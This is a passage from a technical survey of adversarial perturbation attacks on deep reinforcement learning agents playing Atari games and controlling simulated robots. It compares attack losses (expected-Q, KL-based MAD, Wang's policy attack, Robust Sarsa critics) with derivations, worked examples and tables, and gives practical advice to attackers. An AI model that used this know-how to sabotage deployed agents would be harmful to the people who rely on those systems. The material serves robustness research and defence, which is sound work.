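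Suppose the bounds show that each logit in the softmax example can move by at most 0.6. The intervals are then 1.4 to 2.6 for the first action, 0.4 to 1.6 for the second and −0.6 to 0.6 for the third. The second action passes the test because its logit could reach 1.6, which is above the highest lower bound of 1.4. The third could reach only 0.6, so no perturbation within the budget can make it the top action. The attacker should therefore aim at the second action and accept a loss of one point. If the bounds allowed each logit to move by 1, the third action would just pass.

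An action can pass the test and still be unreachable, because the method lets every neuron take its most extreme value at once, even if no single image produces all those values. The intervals also tend to widen with each layer. No reachable action fails the test, however. Pattanaik and colleagues' sampling finds only reachable actions but may miss some. The lowest value among reachable actions therefore lies between the two methods' estimates.

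Oikarinen and colleagues use the bounds to evaluate agents with a measure called Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC). GWC computes the possible actions at each step and makes the agent take the lowest-valued one, or the least probable one for A3C. It needs no perturbed image, so a low GWC score does not prove that any attack could achieve it. On Pong, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, their standard A3C agent kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack but scored −21 by GWC. Either the PGD attack missed perturbations that would have beaten the agent, or the bounds allowed actions that no perturbation could induce. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which. A high GWC score is more informative. Their robustly trained DQN scored 21 by both measures, so an attacker who could pick the lowest-valued possible action at every step would not have lowered its score.

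GWC evaluates only one step at a time, so Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search over all action sequences. The computation this search requires grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they limited it to the first 80 steps of Freeway and checked whether the agent would score its first point. The two methods gave the same result in every episode at three of the five perturbation sizes, and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In the remaining three episodes, GWC overestimated the agent's performance. The greedy choice came close to the true minimum, but the test covered only a robustly trained agent and a very short stretch of a game in which a single wrong move seldom does lasting damage.

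Liang and colleagues also change which Q-values decide the worst action. Their training method, WocaR-RL, learns a second critic that satisfies

Q_adv(s,a) = E[R(s,a) + γ min Q_adv(s',a')],

where the minimum runs over the actions a' that an attacker can reach in the next state s'. They prove that, with the exact reachable set, the solution is the lowest return that any attack within the budget can cause after action a. With the larger set that the bounds produce, it is a lower limit on that return. The critic learns from the agent's stored experience, so Liang and colleagues do not have to run an attack to train it. On two simulated robots, Walker2d and Ant, its estimates rose and fell during training in step with the rewards that the agents earned under a strong learned attack, although the scales differed.

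These two methods serve defenders and evaluators and do not produce perturbations, but an attacker could use them to choose a target. The attacker would select the possible action with the lowest Q_adv and minimise −log π for that action instead of for a_w. If the search failed to make it the top action, the attacker could try the possible action with the next-lowest Q_adv. This would take more computation at every frame, and it would work poorly on standard networks whose bounds are so loose that almost every action counts as possible.

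## Minimising Q-values or advantages directly

Preferred-action and worst-action cross-entropy use the Q-values, at most, to select a single action. An attacker who has an estimate for every action can put all of them into the loss. The expected-Q loss is

L = Σ_a π(a|s+δ) Q(s,a),

which the attacker minimises. It is the average value, in the real state of the game, of whatever the agent does after seeing the altered frame. Sun and colleagues call the attack MinQ.

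The expected-Q loss has the same form as the value of a state under attack, but its Q-values leave out the effect of attacks in later steps, as if the agent were undisturbed from the next step on.

### How the values set the weights

The derivatives of the softmax, each multiplied by the Q-value of its action, add up to

∂L/∂z_a = π_a (Q(s,a) − Σ_b π_b Q(s,b)).

The attacker minimises L, so the logit weights are

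w_a = −π_a (Q(s,a) − Σ_b π_b Q(s,b)).

The sum is the agent's current average value. The attack pushes down actions worth more than this average and pushes up those worth less. It pushes harder on actions that are more probable or whose value is further from the average.

In the three-action example, the average is 4.305 and the weights are about (−0.462, +0.075, +0.387). The disastrous third action gets 84% of the upward push, compared with 27% under preferred-action cross-entropy. The second action gets only 16% because its value of 4 is just below the average.

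Unlike the weights of the two cross-entropies, these weights depend on the size of the Q-values. If the third action were worth 3.9, the weights would be about (−0.229, +0.161, +0.068). Most of the upward push would go to the second action, which is almost as bad as the third and easier to induce. If the third action were worth −1,000, it would get all the upward push, and the weights would have nearly the same proportions as those of worst-action cross-entropy.

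The next table uses the same step rule as before, adding half of each action's current weight to its logit.

| Steps | Probability of first action | Second | Third | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 4.31 |
| 3 | 0.402 | 0.335 | 0.263 | 3.35 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.775 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.925 | 0.33 |

The weight of the second action changes sign along the way. After two steps, the agent's average has fallen to 3.80, so an action worth 4 is now above average and the attack starts to push it down. An agent that always takes the top action switches straight from the first action to the third at the fourth step. (The speed is not comparable with that in the earlier tables, because these weights scale with the Q-values.)

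The two earlier attacks are special cases of this one with cruder Q-values. If the attacker treats all mistakes as equally bad, setting Q to 1 for the preferred action and 0 for all others, L becomes π(a*|s+δ), which is the probability MinBest lowers. If the attacker instead treats all actions except the worst as equally good, setting Q to 0 for the worst action and 1 for all others, L becomes 1 − π(a_w|s+δ). Minimising this raises the probability of the worst action, as worst-action targeting does.

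Real Q-values also handle duplicate buttons, without the attacker needing to know that they are duplicates. In the earlier Pong example, a policy gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two "down" buttons and 0.1 to doing nothing. If "down" is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the weights are (−0.05, −0.04, +0.09), which are in the same proportions as the weights from merging the two buttons by hand.

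Small errors in the Q-values harm the expected-Q loss less than worst-action cross-entropy, where they can determine which of two actions with similar Q-values the attack makes more likely and which it makes less likely. The expected-Q loss treats two such actions almost alike, apart from their probabilities. A large error in a single estimate still distorts every action's weight, because it shifts the average Q-value.

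For a DQN, the softmax temperature affects the gradient direction more than it does for worst-action cross-entropy. The loss pushes the policy towards a disastrous action only if the softmax gives that action enough probability. With Q-values of 5, 4 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the third action has probability 0.005. The weights on the three actions are about (−0.213, +0.189, +0.023), so 89% of the upward push goes to the nearly harmless second action. At a temperature of 10, the weights are about (−0.624, −0.205, +0.829), leaving out the common factor 1/T, and all of the upward push goes to the third action.

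### Values of the real state and values of the altered frame

A DQN outputs Q-values for any frame it receives, so an attacker could also try to lower the outputs Q(s+δ,a). But these can all fall together without changing the agent's action. Suppose one perturbation changes the Q-values from (5, 4, 0) to (2, 1, −3). The agent still takes the first action and loses nothing. Suppose another perturbation changes them to (3.9, 4, 0) instead. The highest Q-value falls only from 5 to 4, but the agent switches to the second action and loses 1 in expected return. An attacker who minimised the highest Q-value would choose the first perturbation, which is the same mistake as minimising V(s+δ).

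This mistake can also enter an expected-Q attack through the gradient. Writing x for the altered frame, and letting both factors depend on it, the product rule gives

∇ Σ_a π(a|x) Q(x,a) = Σ_a Q(x,a) ∇π(a|x) + Σ_a π(a|x) ∇Q(x,a).

Following the first term changes the agent's choice, while following the second makes the frame look like a worse position. In a DQN, the same outputs supply both factors, so the attacker's code must compute the Q-values once at the clean state and hold them constant. If it doesn't, the first-step weights at a temperature of 1 change from (−0.213, +0.189, +0.023) to about (−0.940, −0.078, +0.018). These add up to −1 instead of zero, so part of the attack goes into lowering all the Q-values together.

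Zhang and colleagues found this error in the continuous-action version of Pattanaik and colleagues' attack. In that setting, the policy outputs an action, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and a critic estimates the value of any state and action. Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of Q(s, π(s)) and let s change in both places. The corrected attack follows the gradient of Q(s⁰, π(s)), where s⁰ is the clean state and stays fixed, so the gradient passes only through the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful. The original attack's value check used s⁰, which partly limited the effect of the error.

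*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) builds the correction into a one-step attack called FGM_QAC. The gradient flows from the critic through the policy to the observation, while a stop-gradient operation holds the critic's own copy of the observation fixed. The attacker divides the gradient by its Euclidean length and moves the observation a chosen distance η in the opposite direction. The paper's critic learned only from unperturbed observations, which is another reason not to give it perturbed ones.

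In a multi-step attack, the attacker has to store the clean observation and use it for the critic at every step. If the code instead applies a stop-gradient to the current altered frame, no gradient flows through the critic's observation, but the critic still evaluates the action in the wrong state from the second step on. For discrete actions, the attacker only needs to store one Q-value per action, computed from the clean observation.

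### Why advantages give the same gradient

An attacker could minimise the expected advantage instead. Since A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

Σ_a π(a|s+δ) A(s,a) = Σ_a π(a|s+δ) Q(s,a) − V(s) Σ_a π(a|s+δ).

The probabilities sum to one for every altered frame, so the last term is V(s), the value of the clean state. V(s) doesn't depend on δ, so the two losses differ by a constant and have the same gradient at every point, not only at the clean frame. FGSM and PGD therefore produce the same perturbations with either loss.

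The same argument works for any number the attacker subtracts from all the Q-values, provided that it stays fixed while the frame changes. V(s+δ) changes with the frame, so subtracting it would change the attack. The attacker would then be minimising expected Q minus V(s+δ), and could do so by making the altered frame look like a better position, which doesn't in itself make the agent choose worse actions.

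Advantages do make a difference when an attack uses the network's raw outputs. The dueling networks of Wang and colleagues output a state value and an advantage for each action. Each Q-value is the state value plus the action's advantage, minus the mean advantage over all actions. For any set of logit weights, the attack direction includes the gradient of the state-value output multiplied by the sum of the weights. The weights of the expected-Q loss sum to zero, so this term disappears.

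It does not disappear if the attacker lowers the raw Q-value of the preferred action. In an average Seaquest state, lowering the state-value output by 1% would reduce every Q-value by about 0.15, nearly four times the average gap between the top two actions, without changing the agent's action. Lowering the preferred action's advantage output instead avoids wasting the perturbation on the state value.

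### Comparing states and training a generator

Subtracting V(s) also matters when an attacker compares different states. Suppose the attacker can alter only one of two frames. The first is the example, in which an attack could lower the expected Q-value from 4.3 to 1.0. In the second, the agent is about to lose whatever it does, and an attack could lower the expected Q-value only from 0.1 to 0.05. Choosing the frame with the lowest expected Q-value after the attack would favour the second, even though the attack does little damage there. Choosing the frame with the lowest expected advantage correctly favours the first, because its expected advantage is −3.3, compared with −0.05 for the second.

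FGSM and normalised gradient steps discard this information, because they use the full perturbation budget regardless of how much return the agent could lose. Schott and colleagues use FGM_QAC to set the perturbation's direction and a separate critic to estimate the return for each size η. They then choose the largest η at which the agent can still achieve the worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between worst-case and normal return.

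The method attacks gently where a mistake would be fatal, because its aim is to train robust agents. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage would attack hard there. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, agents fine-tuned with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well over the whole range of perturbation sizes, and α = 0.6 worked best. The experiments do not measure how much freezing the critic's observation contributed.

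*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses advantages, but to train a network that generates perturbations, in a method called the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT). Each advantage applies to a perturbation rather than to the agent's action, and measures how effective that perturbation is in a given state.

The attacker first collects data by running a simple attack, such as random noise or FGSM, against the victim and recording the states, perturbations, actions and rewards. It then trains a Q-network and a V-network on these records to compute the advantages. The generator, a transformer, learns to produce perturbations from the recent history, the current state and the advantage. It looks back over several windows of different lengths so that it can coordinate each perturbation with earlier ones. Its main training loss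 is the squared difference between the action the victim takes on the generated frame and the recorded action.

AAT also needs a score for how well an attack went overall. He and colleagues sum the base-½ logarithms of the victim's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 adds 0 to the attacker's score, ½ adds 1 and ¼ adds 2. A reward of 0 would add infinity, so a game in which most frames give no reward would need its rewards shifted or rescaled first.

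During an attack, another network predicts the advantage from the state alone, and the generator outputs the perturbation in one forward pass, so AAT doesn't compute a gradient through the victim at each step. The proof that Q-values and advantages are interchangeable does not apply to AAT, because the advantage is an input to the generator and steers it towards more effective perturbations. Without the subtraction, an ineffective perturbation from a game the victim was already losing could look better than an effective one from a game it was winning.

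The networks may badly overestimate the advantage in states that the data do not cover. He and colleagues therefore use a bounded, weighted advantage, with a parameter λ that controls the correction. The function A/(1 + λ|A|) preserves the sign and order of the advantages but always lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. With λ = 1, advantages of 1 and 100 become 0.5 and 0.99.

Subtracting a constant from the advantages in the expected-Q loss leaves its gradient unchanged, but bounding them would change it. In the three-action example, applying this function with λ = 1 changes the weights to about (−0.178, +0.092, +0.086). The second action then gets slightly more of the upward push than the third, because the function shrinks the difference between a small mistake and a disastrous one. Bounding makes sense for a generator that learns from unreliable estimates, but a gradient attack with accurate Q-values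 would lose useful information.

### Agents that always take the top action

If the agent always takes its top action, the expected-Q loss reduces to Q(s, π(s+δ)), the clean-state value of the action it chooses. For a DQN with Q-values of 5, 4 and 0, the loss stays at 5 until another action overtakes the first, then jumps to 4 or 0. The gradient is zero between jumps, so the attacker again has to smooth the loss with a softmax.

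The smoothed loss can rank perturbations wrongly. Suppose one perturbation changes the reported Q-values to (5, 2, 4) and another to (3.9, 4, 0). At a temperature of 1, the smoothed loss is 3.67 for the first and 4.43 for the second, so the attacker would choose the first. But the first leaves the top action unchanged and does no harm, while the second makes the agent take an action worth 1 less. Pattanaik and colleagues' value check would avoid this error.

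Sun and colleagues state that, for deterministic agents, minimising the Q-value is equivalent to maximising the probability of the worst action, a_w. This is true if some perturbation within the budget makes the agent take a_w, because the solutions to both problems are then exactly the perturbations that induce a_w.

The equivalence holds only if some allowed perturbation makes the agent choose a_w. Otherwise, a deterministic agent gives a_w a probability of zero under every allowed perturbation, so worst-action targeting rates them all equally, including no perturbation at all. Minimising the Q-value still selects the lowest-valued action that the attacker can induce. If only the first two actions in the example are reachable, this attack makes the agent take the second action and lose one point.

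Sun and colleagues use the equivalence in their proof that minimising the Q-value does not always produce the strongest attack. Their result holds despite the missing condition, because it needs only one counterexample, which can be a game where every action is reachable. The condition matters more in practice, because the two attacks can have quite different effects when the budget is small and the DQN's worst action has a Q-value far below that of its best.

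The MinQ attack in the paper's Atari experiments also differs from the MinQ formula. Sun and colleagues implemented the attack following Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient-based method, with ten iterations. The MinQ scores therefore come from worst-action cross-entropy with a value check, and provide little evidence about the gradient of the expected-Q loss.

### Agents without a Q-network

A2C and PPO agents estimate V(s) but not Q(s,a), so the attacker has to obtain the Q-values elsewhere. The victim's policy is fixed, which makes this easier than ordinary reinforcement learning: the attacker only has to evaluate a policy, not improve one. Zhang and colleagues do this in their Robust Sarsa attack. (Sarsa, short for state, action, reward, state, action, is a standard method for learning Q-values from a policy's own behaviour.)

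The attacker watches the agent play and records each state s and action a, the reward r, and the next state s' and action a'. The attacker then trains a new critic by minimising the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + γQ(s',a'). Training the critic requires no access to the agent's weights, although the attacker needs them later to compute the gradient through the policy.

Zhang and colleagues recommend training a new critic even when the agent's training has already produced one. The agent does not use the old critic when it plays, so that critic can be inaccurate or have uninformative gradients without affecting the agent's behaviour. An attack that relied on such a critic would be weaker, making the agent look more robust than it is.

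Accuracy on the recorded actions is not enough for the continuous-action version. The attacker there has to know how the estimated value changes as the action changes slightly, and a neural network can fit the recorded values while having misleading slopes between them. Robust Sarsa therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

λ max (Q(s,â) − Q(s,a))²,

where the maximum is over all actions â close to a. The penalty makes the critic change gradually around each recorded action. Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound on the maximum, obtained from the same family of techniques as interval bound propagation, and enlarge the neighbourhood gradually during training. They train critics with several values of λ and report the attack that lowers the reward most.

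All their results for this attack come from simulated robotics and other continuous-control tasks. The table shows mean rewards for standard agents over 50 episodes. The DDPG algorithm learns a deterministic continuous policy together with a Q-function.

| Agent and task | No attack | Critic without penalty | Critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
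| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 700 | 336 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 1,362 | 606 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 951 | 959 |

The penalty made the attack stronger in five of the eight cases, and on Inverted Pendulum the attack did nothing without it. It made the attack weaker on Humanoid and slightly weaker on Reacher, and had almost no effect on Walker2d with DDPG. Rewards often vary a lot between episodes, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The paper also gives the same scores for PPO on Hopper with a budget of 0.075 in one place and 0.05 in another.

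These numbers do not show that an Atari attacker needs the penalty. Atari actions have no natural measure of distance between them, and the expected-Q loss treats each action's value as a constant, so the attacker never differentiates the critic with respect to the action. A bigger problem is that a discrete-action critic has little data on actions the policy rarely takes, which also makes a DQN's lowest Q-values unreliable.

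One remedy is to make the agent take random actions in some of the recorded steps. The critic can still learn the original policy's Q-values, however the recorded action was chosen, if its target averages over the next actions with that policy's probabilities: r + γ Σ_b π(b|s')Q(s',b).

An attacker who can save and restore the emulator's state may not need a new critic. They can try each action once from the clean state, record the reward and the next screen, and read V(s') from the agent's own value output. The advantage is then roughly r + γV(s') − V(s). This takes at most 18 extra emulator steps per frame. The emulator provides no gradient, but the expected-Q loss needs only values from it. The estimates are good only if the value output is accurate in the states that follow a bad action, and a well-trained agent has seldom visited those states.

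## Maximising the change in the whole action distribution

For agents without a Q-network, Zhang and colleagues also proposed a loss that needs no values at all. In their maximal action difference (MAD) attack, the attacker maximises

L = Σ_a π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π(a|s+δ)].

This loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and perturbed action distributions. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows without limit as the perturbation pushes the probability of an action the agent would normally take towards zero.

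Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for simulated robots with continuous actions, where the loss reduces to a scaled squared distance between the agent's mean action before and after the perturbation. Sun and colleagues call it MaxDiff and run it on Atari agents. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that learn a model of their visual surroundings, applies the formula above to the softmax probabilities over discrete actions.

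### A ceiling on lost value

The attack comes from a theorem that Zhang and colleagues proved mainly for defence. If Ṽ(s) is the value of a state under the strongest possible attack, then

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_δ D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|s+δ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|. D_TV is the total variation distance, which for discrete actions is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is never more than √(KL/2), so a cap on the KL divergence also caps the lost value.

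If no allowed perturbation changes the action probabilities much, no attack can do much harm. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three states and two actions, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. The policy that does best without an attack has a value of 100, which falls to 0 under attack. A policy that picks actions at random has a value of 50 in both cases, because its action probabilities don't depend on the state it observes.

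An attacker needs the converse, that a large change does a lot of harm, and the theorem does not provide it. Take the three-action example, with clean probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and suppose the attacker can produce only two perturbations:

| Perturbed probabilities | KL divergence | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.21 | 3.00 |

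An attacker who maximised the KL divergence would choose the perturbation in the top row, which raises the expected Q-value from 4.305 to 4.96 by making the agent more likely to take its best action. Total variation would rank the perturbations the same way. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) notes that when an agent always takes its top action, maximising the distance between the two distributions may leave the chosen action unchanged.

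The bound is also very high. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, while the most an agent can lose is 200. The bound therefore exceeds the largest possible loss once an attacker can move about one percentage point of probability from one action to another.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on standard PPO agents, large changes to the action did not always lower the reward. The last column shows results for an attack that combines the MAD loss with the Q-based loss of Robust Sarsa, using whichever weighting lowered the reward most.

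| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On Walker2d, MAD did no more damage than random noise, while Robust Sarsa removed four fifths of the reward with the same budget. Sun and colleagues later ran both attacks on four simulated robots, and Robust Sarsa lowered the reward more than MAD on all four. On Ant, MAD cut the reward from 5,687 to 1,759, and Robust Sarsa cut it to 268. An attacker with a good critic therefore has little reason to use MAD alone, at least for continuous actions.

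### No gradient at the clean frame

The clean probabilities do not depend on δ, so the only part of the loss that changes with the frame is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s+δ). This is a cross-entropy with the whole clean distribution as its target, where preferred-action cross-entropy has a one-hot target. The derivation is otherwise the same and gives logit weights of

w_a = π(a|s+δ) − π(a|s).

The attack pushes up the probability of every action that has already become more probable and pushes down that of every action that has become less probable. At δ = 0, no probabilities have changed, so every action's weight in the gradient is zero and FGSM from the clean frame would return the clean frame.

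Replacing the KL divergence with another smooth measure of difference still gives a zero gradient at the clean frame, because any such measure has its minimum where the two distributions are equal. This applies to the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ_a √(π(a|s) π(a|s+δ)), used in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025). The paper's case for comparing whole distributions is that an agent with continuous actions can escape an attack on one action by taking a neighbouring one. This argument is weaker for Atari, where actions have no such neighbours.

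Zhang and colleagues noticed the zero gradient and avoided it by adding Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Under an ℓ∞ budget, their algorithm takes the sign of the sum. On the first step the sum is pure noise, so each input moves up or down at random by one step size, which amounts to a random start. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same noise in its version of MAD.

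*CIVA*'s printed algorithm starts at δ = 0 and follows the sign of the gradient without adding noise, so in exact arithmetic it would never leave the clean frame. In practice, rounding errors or randomness inside the agent might still move it, but the direction of the first step would then be arbitrary.

The starting point matters because the attack amplifies whatever the noise has done. For small logit shifts Δz_a, the loss is approximately

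½ [Σ_a π_a Δz_a² − (Σ_a π_a Δz_a)²],

which is half the variance of the shifts under the clean policy. Reversing every shift leaves this number unchanged, so a harmful change scores about the same as its helpful opposite. If the noise in the example happens to raise the third logit by 0.1, the weights become about (−0.0062, −0.0023, +0.0085), and the attack goes on pushing the agent towards its worst action. If the noise lowers that logit by 0.1, the weights are about (+0.0057, +0.0021, −0.0079), and the attack pushes the agent away from it. These weights are small, but that makes no difference to FGSM.

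Preferred-action cross-entropy avoids both problems. Its one-hot target differs from any softmax distribution, so its weights are not zero at the clean frame and always push the preferred action down. Zhang and colleagues used this loss to attack DQNs, starting their search from the clean frame without noise.

### Exchanging the two distributions

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposed a loss that looks almost the same but behaves quite differently. The aim is to minimise the expected-Q loss, Σ_a π(a|s+δ) Q(s,a), without knowing any Q-values. Wang claims that if the policy is optimal, an attacker can get the same perturbation by maximising

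L = −Σ_a π(a|s+δ) log π(a|s).

Wang calls this the policy attack. It has the perturbed probabilities outside the logarithm and the clean ones inside, the reverse of MAD.

The proof treats the policy at each state as the solution to a constrained problem. The policy maximises Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a), but its entropy, a measure of randomness, must not fall below some floor C_s. If every action has a positive probability, the standard conditions for a constrained maximum give

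Q(s,a) = μ_s log π(a|s) + a constant,

where μ_s is positive and the same for every action in that state. The policy is therefore a softmax of its Q-values with temperature μ_s. Substituting this expression into the expected-Q loss turns it into μ_s Σ_a π(a|s+δ) log π(a|s) plus a constant. Minimising that is the same as maximising L, and the attacker does not need to know μ_s.

In effect, the policy attack is the expected-Q loss with log-probabilities in place of Q-values. Its logit weights follow directly:

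w_a = −π(a|s+δ) [log π(a|s) − Σ_b π(b|s+δ) log π(b|s)].

In the three-action example, they are about (−0.283, +0.141, +0.142) at the clean frame, so the attack can start without noise. The policy attack's loss equals the KL divergence from the perturbed to the clean distribution plus the entropy of the perturbed policy. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean frame, so the first step only makes the agent more random.

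Later steps have a definite target, the action that was least probable at the clean state. The loss is linear in the perturbed probabilities, so it is highest when the agent always takes that action. MAD has no such target because it rewards any large departure from the clean distribution. Of the two perturbations in the earlier table, the policy attack would choose the harmful one, which has a loss of 1.36, compared with 0.43 for the other.

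The next table follows the policy attack with the same step rule as before.

| Steps | Probability of first action | Second | Third | Loss | Expected Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 4.31 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.360 | 0.135 | 1.04 | 3.96 |
| 6 | 0.341 | 0.462 | 0.197 | 1.26 | 3.55 |
| 9 | 0.227 | 0.490 | 0.283 | 1.46 | 3.09 |
| 12 | 0.155 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 1.67 | 2.50 |

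An agent that always takes the top action switches to the second action at the fifth step of the attack and to the third at the thirteenth. If the attack stopped between those steps, the agent would lose only one point.

An attacker can easily put the two policies in the wrong order when computing the cross-entropy. Wang's prose describes the loss as the cross-entropy of the perturbed and unperturbed policies, and only the formula shows which comes first. A programmer who passed the clean probabilities to a standard cross-entropy function as its target would get the MAD gradient, which is zero at the start. The pseudocode also mistakenly defines the loss without the minus sign and then increases it, which would strengthen the agent's existing preferences. Given the attack's results, the actual program probably did not do this.

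### Do log-probabilities rank bad actions correctly?

The equivalence depends on what "optimal" means. A policy that is optimal in the ordinary sense gives every inferior action zero probability, so its log-probabilities cannot rank those actions. The entropy floor produces the softmax relation. PPO imposes no such floor, but its training often includes a small entropy bonus, which would lead to a similar relation if training reached an exact optimum in every state.

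The three-action example does not satisfy the relation. Its logits fall by 1 from each action to the next, while its Q-values fall by 1 and then by 4, so no single μ_s fits both gaps. The log-probabilities still rank the actions correctly, but the gap between the first and third actions is only twice the gap between the first and second, whereas in Q-values it is five times as large. The third action therefore gets half of the initial upward push, compared with 84% under the expected-Q loss.

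A trained agent's probabilities can also rank actions in the wrong order. The softmax relation would give Pong's duplicate buttons equal probabilities, but training gives the agent no reason to use them equally often. Suppose the agent gives 0.89 to one "down" button, 0.01 to its duplicate and 0.10 to doing nothing. The initial weights are about (−0.235, +0.042, +0.192), so most of the upward push goes to doing nothing, which has a different effect in the game. But the loss is highest when the agent always presses the duplicate, which has the same effect as the original button, so a better search could turn a harmful perturbation into a harmless one.

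This ranking is least reliable for rare actions, as are a DQN's Q-values. A rare action's log-probability may depend more on how quickly training suppressed the action than on how much damage it would do.

For a DQN with a softmax over its Q-values, the relation holds by construction, because log π(a|s) is Q(s,a)/T plus a constant. The policy attack and the expected-Q attack are therefore identical, but the attacker gains nothing from this, since the network already outputs the Q-values.

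### Wang's experiments on three Atari games

Wang tested the attack on PPO agents playing Boxing, Space Invaders and Carnival. Each search started at a random point and took seven PGD steps, with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale (about 0.016 on a 0–1 scale). Each score is the mean over 2,500 episodes, from five trained agents with ten environment seeds per agent and 50 episodes per seed. The table shows the results for agents with standard training.

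| Attack | Boxing | Space Invaders | Carnival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 2,836 | 4,387 |
| Random noise | 98.7 | 2,846 | 4,389 |
| Preferred-action cross-entropy | 11.2 | 133 | 766 |
| Least probable action as target | −8.9 | 68 | 524 |
| Policy attack | −5.7 | 63 | 542 |

The policy attack did more damage than preferred-action cross-entropy in every game. It did more damage than the least-probable-action target only on Space Invaders, by five points. These two losses have the same maximum, which may explain why their scores are so close. At this budget, every gradient attack removed most of the score, which leaves little room for differences between them.

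Wang also attacked agents from three kinds of adversarial training, in which the agent sees perturbed frames while it learns. The policy attack gave the lowest score in seven of these nine cases, although some of the margins on Boxing were less than one point. The clearest difference was on Space Invaders, for agents that trained normally and then retrained on perturbed frames. They scored 1,975 under the policy attack, 2,148 under preferred-action cross-entropy and 2,250 with the least probable action as the target.

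Targeting the least probable action did more damage than preferred-action cross-entropy on all three standard agents, but less in seven of the nine defended cases. This is probably because an attack often can't make a hard-to-disturb agent choose its least probable action. The policy attack pushes up the probabilities of several actions, so it can still cause a smaller error.

These scores show that the policy attack works, but not that it is equivalent to minimising expected Q. To test the equivalence, Wang would have needed to run an expected-Q attack with a separately trained critic, or at least compare the agents' log-probabilities with measured action values, but did neither. Even the attack listed as Pattanaik and colleagues' method used no Q-values, because Wang relied on the softmax relation to choose its target from the policy.

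Wang measured how much the random start matters. For each of 50,000 states per game, Wang ran the search from 50 random points within the budget and recorded the largest KL divergence between any two of the resulting action distributions. On standard PPO agents these divergences were often large, even at the end of training, so maximising the same loss on the same frame could lead to very different behaviour. A single run may therefore stop well short of the highest loss, and an attacker with enough compute should try several starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

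## What happens to each gradient when the policy is confident

In the three-action example, the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 0.665, which leaves 0.335 for the other two. A trained policy can give nearly all the probability to one action, for instance when only one move in Pong will reach the ball. The softmax is then saturated, meaning that the derivatives of its probabilities with respect to the logits are close to zero. All the losses described so far use the softmax, but saturation affects some of them far more than others.

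### The gradient as a sum of gaps

Under preferred-action cross-entropy, the preferred action has a weight of −(1 − π_{a*}) and every other action b has a weight of π_b. The other probabilities add up to 1 − π_{a*}, so the gradient is a sum over the gaps between the preferred action and its rivals:

∇L = Σ_{b≠a*} π_b ∇(z_b − z_{a*}).

All the probabilities here are those at the perturbed observation. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, use the same form to study attacks on image classifiers. It gives an upper limit on the size of the gradient:

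‖∇L‖ ≤ (1 − π(a*|s+δ)) · max_b ‖∇(z_b − z_{a*})‖.

If the preferred action has a probability of 0.999, the gradient is at most a thousandth as long as that of the steepest gap.

The loss also equals log(1 + e^{−m}), where the margin m = z_{a*} − log Σ_{b≠a*} exp(z_b) is roughly the preferred action's logit minus the largest other logit. Its gradient is (1 − π_{a*}) times the gradient of −m. The factor 1 − π_{a*} shrinks the gradient as the policy becomes more confident, while the margin alone determines its direction.

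### The example with larger logits

Multiplying the example's logits by five gives (10, 5, 0) and probabilities of about 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.000045. The Q-values come from a separate critic, so they are still 5, 4 and 0. The last two columns show how much of the upward push goes to the disastrous third action before and after the scaling.

| Loss | Weight of first action | Second | Third | Third action's share before | After |
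|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-action cross-entropy | −0.0067 | +0.0067 | +0.00005 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Expected-Q loss | −0.0069 | +0.0066 | +0.0002 | 84% | 3% |
| Wang's policy attack | −0.034 | +0.033 | +0.0004 | 50% | 1.3% |
| Worst-action cross-entropy | −0.993 | −0.007 | +1.000 | 100% | 100% |

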